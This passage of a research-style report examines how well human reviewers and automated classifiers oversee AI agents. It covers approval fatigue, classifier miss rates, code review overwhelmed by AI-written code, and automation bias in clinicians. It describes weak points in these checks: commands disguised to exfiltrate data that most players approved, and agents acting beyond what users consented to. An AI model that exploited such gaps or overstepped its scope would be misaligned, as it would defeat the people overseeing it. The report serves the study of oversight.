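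Players of the game caught dangerous commands more often when the danger was obvious. They missed only 12% of plainly destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, but 35% of commands that read stored credentials or otherwise reached outside the project. The most-missed command, which 65% of players approved, appeared to run a routine analysis of the program's size. It actually ran a script stored elsewhere in the project, and the log just above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside server. Players missed three commands disguised this way 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. Players missed this many threats even while looking for them, so a prompt that shows only a command's name can hardly justify a large risk reduction factor.

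The game is useful for learning which commands people recognise. Anthropic's figure, despite its flaws, is the better starting point for estimating protection in daily work, because real users also encounter dangerous requests rarely and without warning.

### Can asking more often make a system less safe?

If each approval request uses up some attention, asking about a harmless action leaves the person less alert when a dangerous one arrives. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect. In the model, an automatic guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a person, so lowering the threshold means asking more often.

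Turan assumes that the person's detection rate depends on the number of requests already handled, ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If the reviewer's capacity C is 25, they catch every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The detection rate then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% after 65 requests, and it stays there. A dangerous action can get through if the guard allows it without asking or if a tired reviewer approves it. When the guard asks more often, it misses fewer dangerous actions, but the reviewer misses more.

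Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions with hand-assigned labels, most of them hard to judge.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, more dangerous actions get through when the system asks about every action than when it asks selectively. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed decline in attention and that nobody fitted the curve to real reviewers. The percentages also depend on the set of actions, two thirds of which Turan counted as dangerous.

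The model's most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous actions even early in a session, and at rates that low, asking less often helps little. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, one of them dangerous, and detection falls linearly from 17% at the first prompt to 5% at the fiftieth, then stays there. A person asked about all 100 would catch the dangerous action about 8% of the time. If a guard forwarded only 20 of them, and included the dangerous one nine times in ten, the person would catch it about 13% of the time. The risk reduction factor would rise only from 1.09 to 1.15. If the guard simply blocked those 20 actions, it would stop the dangerous one 90% of the time, but it would also stop about 19 harmless ones.

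Yan's experiment offers a small test of whether people pay more attention when they get fewer prompts. In one group, a model handled the actions it classified as safe, which cut the prompts from 18 to 10 but left all seven overreaching actions for the person to judge. That group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who judged everything. This suggests that removing harmless prompts won't automatically make people examine the others more closely. It doesn't refute Turan's model, because the groups were small and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

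Attention also seems to depend on what happened recently, which the formula leaves out. When a hidden fault came directly after a visible failure by the agent, participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct piece of work came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, if a single success undoes the effect of a failure, people reviewing a reliable agent will be at the low end of their range of attention nearly all the time.

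### Where the classifier misses most

The classifier's factor of 9 comes from commands that were clearly dangerous. It does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic's earlier account reports a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, a factor of about 6. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the risk but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

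In April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues) tested this weakness with 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the acceptable risk was not. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those it should have stopped. One reason is that auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project without a check by the classifier, and 93 of the 253 actions were edits of this kind. Of the 160 actions the classifier did evaluate, it missed 70% of those it should have stopped and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

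A miss rate of 81% gives a risk reduction factor of about 1.2, the same as for Anthropic's human testers. Ji and colleagues chose difficult tasks and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's figures for ordinary use. They also tested an earlier version than the August experiment did. But given their result, the factor of 9 can't be assumed to hold for vague instructions, which people often give agents.

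In ambiguous cases, the person has one advantage over the classifier because they know what the request was supposed to mean. Ji and colleagues did not have people judge the same actions, so it is unclear how much of that advantage would remain when people face a stream of prompts. Which actions are dangerous is also partly a matter of opinion. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles, it marked 45 as safe in the role of a cautious reviewer and 87 in the role of a pragmatic one. A detection rate might therefore vary considerably depending on whose labels it is measured against.

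According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has since become the default on every plan. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice may be consistent with its experiment, because someone who gets one such request a week, about a system they run and would have to repair, could plausibly do much better than a tester at the fiftieth prompt.

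## What happens to review when AI produces more than people can read?

On most software teams, a programmer submits each proposed change as a pull request, and a colleague is supposed to read it before it becomes part of the program. Code review ought to be a stronger barrier than a permission prompt, which takes a second to approve, because the reviewer sees the whole change and can spend hours on it. But it works only if reviewers have time to read every change, and AI has sped up writing code far more than reading it.

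### The arithmetic of capacity

Naito expresses the condition for proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewer time available.

Suppose ten engineers each spend six hours a week on review and read 300 lines of code an hour, though real speeds vary with the difficulty of the code. The team can read 18,000 lines a week. If 60 changes of 200 lines each arrive in a week, reading them takes 40 of the team's 60 hours.

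Suppose the team's output grows as fast as Meta's. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one year lines per change rose by 105.9% and changes per developer by 51%. It attributes over 80% of the increase to AI agents.

| | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 60 | 91 |
| Lines per change | 200 | 412 |
| Lines per week | 12,000 | 37,300 |
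| Reading hours needed | 40 | 124 |
| Reading hours available | 60 | 60 |

At a steady rate of growth, the team runs out of hours for review after about four months. Faster reading only delays this. At 600 lines an hour, the team would need 62 hours a week by the end of the first year and 193 by the end of the second. The example may somewhat overstate Meta's growth, because Meta's figure for lines per change covers only changes that people submitted.

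The team could keep reading carefully and let the rest wait, but the backlog would grow by more than a week's reading every week. It could instead read everything less carefully, giving each change about 40 minutes, as it did at the start, even though changes would be twice as long. Or it could read 48% of the code carefully and merge the rest unread. If reviewers catch 90% of the harmful changes they read, and harmful changes are spread evenly, they would catch only 43% overall. The risk reduction factor would fall from 10 to 1.8.

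Some reviewers already have very little time for each change. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one engineer with 16 years' experience reported 6 to 10 hours of review a week and 100 pull requests, which allows about four to six minutes for each. Another reported the same hours but only 8 pull requests, which allows at least 45 minutes for each. At 300 lines an hour, the first engineer could review only 30 lines in six minutes, though the pull requests may be that small.

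### When changes wait for a reviewer

When reviewers can't keep up, the safest result is a queue, because unmerged code can't do harm, though delaying a fix can. At Meta, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, and Adams and colleagues found thousands of changes waiting for review in some large groups.

Queues have grown at many other companies too. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from Jellyfish, an engineering analytics company, to study software firms before and after they adopted AI coding agents. Firms adopted the agents at different times, so those that had not yet adopted them served as a comparison for those that had. After adoption, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The paper's November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, and *Code Review Is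 the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that version's main estimates.

| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
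| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

An August version, with data up to March 2026, reported less growth in code (30% more lines and 23% more pull requests), but it already showed the slowdown in review.

Review labour grew almost exactly as fast as the number of lines of code, so these firms seem to have maintained review time per line by moving people from writing to reviewing. Review also remained effective, if bug reports are a fair measure of the faults that review misses. Pull requests rose by about 36% and bug reports did not increase, so by that measure the share of pull requests in which review missed a bug would have fallen by about a quarter.

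Woodruff, who writes about software design, had argued that same week that most teams respond to the growing volume of code by rubber-stamping it, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff now describes the bottleneck as a safeguard working under heavy load. That seems fair for ordinary bugs but less certain for serious harm because, as Woodruff notes, the paper has no data on production incidents, and firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. A rare but catastrophic fault would barely change the number of bug reports. Some of the extra comments may also concern style or clarity.

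I also doubt that firms could keep this up if their output grew as fast as Meta's. In my worked example, the amount of code roughly triples in a year, whereas at these firms it rose by 44%. New reviewers are hard to find quickly, since 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code.

Much of the additional code that AI produces never reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) attribute this to human bottlenecks later in production, where they estimate that AI effort is a poor substitute for human effort. According to Quartz (2026), their study covered more than 100,000 developers, and the latest tools increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. Review is only one of the steps between writing and release, so these figures don't show how much of the unreleased code reviewers stopped.

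### When people read less closely

Open-source projects show a different pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed AI-related projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, where developers share and review code. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

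The share of ordinary pull requests that received a formal review from another person held steady at about 80%, so someone who looked only at whether reviews took place would have missed a sharp drop in human comments. Comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their 2024 level for changes with visible signs of AI use and to 46% for the others.

Over the same period, regular contributors with evidence of AI use increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 202%. Three times as much code with 36% as many comments per line comes to about 1.1 times as many comments in total. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with a pooled rate, but it is what one would expect if reviewers spread a fixed amount of attention over more code.

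Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer can read carefully and find nothing to say, and AI-written code may contain more routine lines that need no comment. Automatic tools may also have replaced some human comments. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive. But they cite earlier research in which projects with more participation in review had fewer defects after release, so a decline this large is some cause for concern.

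At the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, comments per line instead rose by about 30%. One possible reason is that a firm can order its programmers to write less and review more, while an open-source project usually can't. The amount of code also grew much less at the firms.

#### Habit or earned trust?

Reviewers may also read less closely because they have come to expect good code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The study sorted the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. Between the least and most experienced groups, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments per review fell by 22%.

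The typical reviewer probably changed less. When Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's work, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The larger increase may partly reflect who was in each group, since only prolific reviewers can have long experience. About half the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains why approval of AI-written pull requests rose. If so, this would be a slower form of the approval fatigue seen with permission prompts. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The size of AI pull requests stayed about the same. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

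The same changes would appear if the AI's code had improved. Better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments, and there is no reason to expect human-written code to have improved at the same time. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025. The link between approvals and comments is also weak evidence of carelessness, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say about it than one who sends it back.

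Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by checking whether a reviewer's experience or the date better predicted approval. Experience did, which is some evidence against the idea that new versions of the agents caused approval to rise. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer tasks, and would then receive better code. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out earned trust.

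The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because it includes time when nobody was looking at the pull request. A better test would be to plant similar faults in early and late pull requests and see whether reviewers catch fewer in the late ones.

Even if reviewers are becoming more careless, AI agents may not be the cause. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied 669 developers from the same collection of pull requests, before and after they began to work with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did the reviews of 228 developers in projects without agents. Awan concludes that the decline reflects a wider trend in software development. The developers who used agents also tested slightly more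 and wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer. However, developers in the projects without agents may have submitted AI-written code under their own names, which would weaken the comparison.

If the code has improved, fewer harmful changes reach the reviewer, but a reviewer who has relaxed will still miss a larger share of them. In its safety case, an organisation could reasonably credit the AI with the improvement, but it shouldn't keep using a detection rate measured when the reviewer read more carefully.

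### When nobody reads the change

Many AI-written changes receive no recorded human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer on GitHub for 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests that established projects merged in May and June 2026. The figure ranged from 12.5% for Cursor to 66.7% for Claude Code, though the sample is too small to rank the agents reliably. Whoever merged the code may have read it without leaving a record, but the median pull request from OpenAI's Codex was merged within 11 minutes.

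Bodkin and colleagues found the least review where the volume was highest. They identified 42 accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. The share of these accounts' pull requests that people formally reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% by the end of the study. Among accounts in projects that were active throughout, the share fell less, to about 40%.

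#### How Meta chooses what to skip

Skipping review does much less damage if the skipped changes are the safe ones. Suppose the team in the worked example could find the half of its code that contained only 5% of the harmful changes. If it merged that half unread and read the rest properly, it would still catch about 86% of harmful changes, for a risk reduction factor of about 7 instead of 1.8.

Meta attempts something like this with a system called RADAR. Changes from automated sources with a good record can go live without human review if the changes pass several checks. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code subject to financial regulation. A machine learning model then estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident, and a language model reads the code and rejects the change if it detects a danger sign. Changes produced by some simple, fully specified transformations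 skip the last two checks because engineers have approved the transformations themselves.

Approved changes from automated sources take effect after a set period unless a person rejects them, which reverses the advisory pattern. Some changes written by people can go live before a person reviews them. Reviewing them afterwards can limit the damage from a fault but can't prevent it from taking effect.

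By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the usual rate. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it handles only changes that looked safe to begin with. In an example from Adams and colleagues, Meta's risk model flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged changes would have less than a tenth of the flagged changes' incident rate, whoever reviewed them.

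According to a footnote, Meta's own experts went through the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught them either. But the experts were judging in hindsight, and incidents are not the only kind of harm. The count would not include a security hole that nobody has exploited yet.

Meta is also trying to direct reviewers to the parts of a code change that most need their attention. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a tool that marks those parts in AI-written changes, on the grounds that traditional review can no longer keep up.

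#### Do AI laboratories still read their code?

The companies that build the most capable models are among the heaviest users of AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Google's chief executive added that engineers approve the code, but engineers can approve code without reading it closely.

Some employees of AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and warned that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who uses the pseudonym roon, said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago, but now have little choice except to ask a second copy of the model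 to read what the first one wrote. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as its Claude models write it. It also reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, where "led" means that Claude did most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which people rely on automatic reviews and step in only for exceptions, and he places Anthropic at that stage.

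These statements come from a few individuals and companies, and none gives the share of code that a person reads. People who have stopped reading code may also be more likely to mention it than people who still do. Bodkin and colleagues found no leading laboratory that publishes measurements of how well its staff understand AI-written work. They propose measuring this through comprehension audits, or oral examinations of the people responsible.

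*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Much of this was probably intermediate work that nobody needed to read, so the amount that needed review will have grown less. Epoch AI examined only merged code from 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed included work that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The estimates are uncertain because language models made them, but a person who merges that much code in a day has little time to check it.

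### Scientific peer review

Science has a similar problem, made harder because anyone can submit a paper. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints in which researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Even before that, the number of published articles had been growing faster than the number of active researchers.

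All three responses to overload appear in Naito's examples. The preprint server arXiv has restricted submissions. In 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review and position papers that had not already passed peer review, and in 2026 it limited each person to two submissions a month. Some reviewers seem to have handed the reading to AI, since an estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. About one in twenty papers accepted by two other leading conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. A reviewer could have found these by looking them up, so their presence suggests that no reviewer checked them.

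Conference reviews may always have missed such references, so the last figure doesn't prove that reviewers now read less carefully. Patent offices provide better evidence that time affects the quality of review. When promotion left examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Naito argues that hiring can't solve the problem for long. If the work grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, the work must eventually exceed capacity. When the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by 2.6 years. At the growth rate in the worked example, the delay would be about seven months. More accurate AI may not help much either, because people still have to act on each output they accept, so more acceptable outputs create more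 work.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption about review capacity. Naito acknowledges that if capacity also grows by a constant percentage, and at least as fast as the work, the shortage never occurs. People who expect AI tools to keep human review workable are in effect assuming this kind of growth. The growth in submissions could also level off, and Naito describes the whole model as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

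Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review. An institution would score each submission by countable features, such as pages, claims and references, and delay submissions above a set total. Under Naito's assumptions, this postpones the shortage by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. The advantage mostly disappears if submitters learn to get around the limit within about six years. Size is also a poor guide to danger, at least in software, where a single line can delete a database.

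A company can apply such a limit more easily than a scientific field can, because it controls its own AI agents. Meta already caps how many changes each automated task can merge without review, at between 10 and 2,000 a day. But limits reduce output, and some companies are trying to increase it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that had committed to doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's model has software output growing by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. This difference gives managers a strong reason to make review faster, but a record of approval times won't show whether anyone is still reading the code.

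## Can a reviewer judge work that is beyond their own expertise?

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer can stop only the faults they can recognise. This becomes a problem when AI produces work the reviewer could not have done. But reviewers don't always need the producer's skill, because some results are much easier to check than to produce.

### When is checking easier than producing?

A school timetable may take days to build, but anyone can confirm that it never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. The check is easy because the school can state the requirement exactly and the timetable contains all the evidence. Code meets these two conditions less well, data analyses less well still, and long-term plans least of all.

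| Work | What a reviewer can verify directly | What takes redoing the work | What only the consequences reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether it gives the right result on chosen inputs | Whether the design overlooks a case | Whether it survives real use and real attackers |
| Data analysis | Whether the sums are right and the figures match the data | Whether other reasonable choices would reverse the result | Whether the finding holds in new data |
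| Long-term plan | Whether the costs add up and the dates fit | Whether a better option exists | Whether the forecasts come true |

A reviewer can sometimes check a program's output without understanding the program. For example, anyone can see that a list is in order without knowing how it was sorted. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried, while a requirement such as "no stranger can ever log in" applies to every possible input. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a familiar situation in which the tests pass and the change is short and tidy, but the reviewer may still be unable to tell whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters, or which of the agent's decisions carried the most risk. Machine-checked proofs, like those used in mathematics, can cover every input, but a person still has to judge whether the proved statement is the right one.

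A data analysis can mislead even when its calculations are correct. For example, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined how people review pull requests written by AI agents. For 40.1% of those pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Someone checking either version of the analysis would find no errors in the calculations. To discover the reversal, they would need to know the field well enough to think of redoing the analysis with the other definition.

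Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written code. In Amplifying's smaller sample, taken a few months later, the share was about three times as high. AI can rerun an analysis under dozens of definitions with little effort, but somebody still has to decide which definitions are reasonable.

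Direct checks cover less of a long-term plan than of other work. A reviewer of a ten-year maintenance plan for a chemical plant can confirm that the budget adds up and that no two shutdowns overlap. To find out whether the plan misses a better option, they would have to redo much of the planning. They would learn whether the pipes corrode as slowly as the plan assumes only years later, when it is too late to replace them early.

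Reviewers may not recognize a mistake even after seeing its consequences. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them. By following the AI's advice, they had apparently produced the evidence that seemed to confirm it.

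According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI system's output when it is harder to verify independently. If so, reviewers will be least careful with the outputs that are hardest to check directly.

### What professionals do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking it oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 synthesis that attributes it to how people divide their attention, and adds that language models may strengthen it because their advice comes with a fluent explanation.

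*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which was the best-known evidence before language models became common in clinics. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's should be, which ought to have made the radiologists more suspicious.

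*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Its first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

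These averages cover all six cases. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, they were right on only about 62% of the altered ones. Even that figure may overstate how well they catch errors, because NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, and the rest could not have been misled by it. However, the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so part of the gap comes from losing that help rather than from being misled by the errors.

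*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates the two effects. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran in every consultation, but whether the doctor saw its suggestions was random. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the consultations where the doctor saw it and 38.8% of those where the doctor didn't.

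So doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without any influence from it, presumably because the case was misleading. The extra 17 points could be automation bias, but they could also be chance, since the difference was not statistically significant. Either way, the doctor failed to stop the error more than half the time. (The company that makes the assistant is among the authors' affiliations, and the study found that the assistant improved accuracy overall.)

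#### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined whether sources help people check a language model's answers. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw the model's answers with passages from guidelines and textbooks, judged whether the passages supported those answers, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

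In 48 cases the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. When physicians thought none of the passages supported the model's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the citations, so the citations may not have caused the difference. But a passage about the right disease can easily be mistaken for proof of a claim it doesn't contain, and a reviewer needs some expertise to notice the mistake.

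The published counts also show how the physicians would have performed as a barrier. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In those cases, the physicians were right 52% of the time before seeing the model's answer and 34% of the time (31 of 92) afterwards. On the questions the model got right, they had initially been right 73% of the time, so the model tended to err on questions that the physicians also found hard.

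#### How different kinds of explanation compare

Some explanations seem to help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, a larger gain than from a bare diagnosis or a list of five possible diagnoses.

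Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explained reasoning helps physicians notice errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses only partly support this. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of those that came with little or no explanation. The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses. Radiologists did much worse with the list, following its top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. However, each format was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, and not always on the same ones.

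#### Outside the laboratory

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya where staff could ask a language model for advice. Physicians on the review panel judged 115 of the responses to contain a potentially harmful recommendation. Clinic staff fully adopted 25 of these, partly adopted 42 and did not act on the other 48.

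Staff may not have recognised even those 48 as harmful. In 62% of all consultations they changed nothing after reading the advice, so they often ignored good advice too. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful recommendations, and in 118 cases the tool fully or partly removed a risk from the clinician's own notes. The study was observational and mostly covered staff with shorter training than physicians, but it involved real patients and naturally occurring errors.

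The results of these studies can be converted into rough risk reduction factors.

| Who checked the advice | What counts as stopping an error | Share stopped | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-trained physicians, Pakistan | Correct diagnosis despite planted error | About 62% (estimated) | 2.6 |
| Physicians in dermatology | Correct final answer despite wrong advice | 34% | 1.5 |
| Family doctors, Spain | First diagnosis differed from the AI's wrong one | 44% | 1.8 |
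| Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning | Diagnosis differed from the AI's wrong one | 70% | 3.3 |
| Radiologists shown a list | Diagnosis differed from the AI's wrong one | 20–37% | 1.3–1.6 |
| Clinic staff, Kenya | Harmful recommendation not acted on | 42% | 1.7 |

The rows measure somewhat different things, and a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may still choose another wrong one. But all the factors are well below ten, even though the reviewers had relevant training and far fewer outputs to review than a programmer with a coding agent.

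*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a lower rate of automation bias, with pathology experts giving up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right, so the percentage doesn't measure how often the experts stopped an error. When they switched to the AI's view, they gave up a correct judgement more often (38 times) than a wrong one (29 times).

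Most of these studies used GPT-4, GPT-4o or Llama 4, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But if the remaining errors are mostly in cases that people also find hard, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

### How far expertise protects

The trials mostly involved people working within their own profession. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, instead asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 pictures, and the AI was wrong about two of them. When a language model explained the AI's advice, correct advice raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. When the AI gave only a prediction, the changes were 8.6 and 14.6 points.

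Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a picture, and found that wrong advice barely affected their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports Xu's interpretation that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while people with less experience treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

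That seems plausible, but the physicians appeared resilient partly because the task was difficult. Without AI, they put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice couldn't lower their accuracy much. Even with AI advice that was right about four times in five, they reached only about 33%, which suggests that they also ignored a lot of good advice.

A comparison on the same task better supports the value of expertise. Medical students were more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* likewise found much less automation bias among more senior trainees in breast imaging, though with only 20 participants. The mammography experiment showed the same pattern. People who approve work beyond their expertise are in the same position as the students or the lay participants.

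Reviewers who lack the relevant expertise are at a further disadvantage because, like anyone who approves an AI's output, they see it before forming their own view. When physicians saw the AI's suggestion and a language model's explanation first, the proportion who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, suggests asking users for their own hypothesis before showing them the AI's. This works for a diagnosis, which takes a few words, but reviewers of a plan or a program would have to do the work themselves to write down their own answer first.

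### When the AI is better than its reviewer

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the language model alone was right in 87.5% of cases, while physicians who had its help were right in 82.6%. The physicians avoided 31 of its errors but gave wrong answers in 67 cases that the model had got right.

Other trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two in which physicians with GPT-4 did no better, or not reliably better, than GPT-4 alone. It also describes a 2026 trial in which the AI gave its opinion either before or after the physician. The order made no decisive difference. Both orders improved on conventional resources, but neither reliably beat the AI alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. An August 2026 essay in JAMA, covered by Medical Economics, argued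 that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the combination.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still be useful, because they may catch a few faults that the AI always misses. The risk of relying on such a reviewer depends on what happens after a rejection. A doctor who rejects a diagnosis has to replace it, possibly with a worse one, whereas a programmer who rejects a change can usually leave the old code running. Even a fairly weak reviewer may therefore reduce harm when reviewing code, provided that they don't reject so much good work that people start to bypass them.

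### Fluent code with no author to ask

Programmers describe a similar problem. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and used language models to sort the claims in a sample of 3,100 that discussed code review in 2025 and 2026. They used these claims to build a theory of how AI changes review. The material is opinion and over-represents enthusiasts and people with something to sell, and some of it may be AI-written. It can therefore suggest explanations but can't show how common a problem is.

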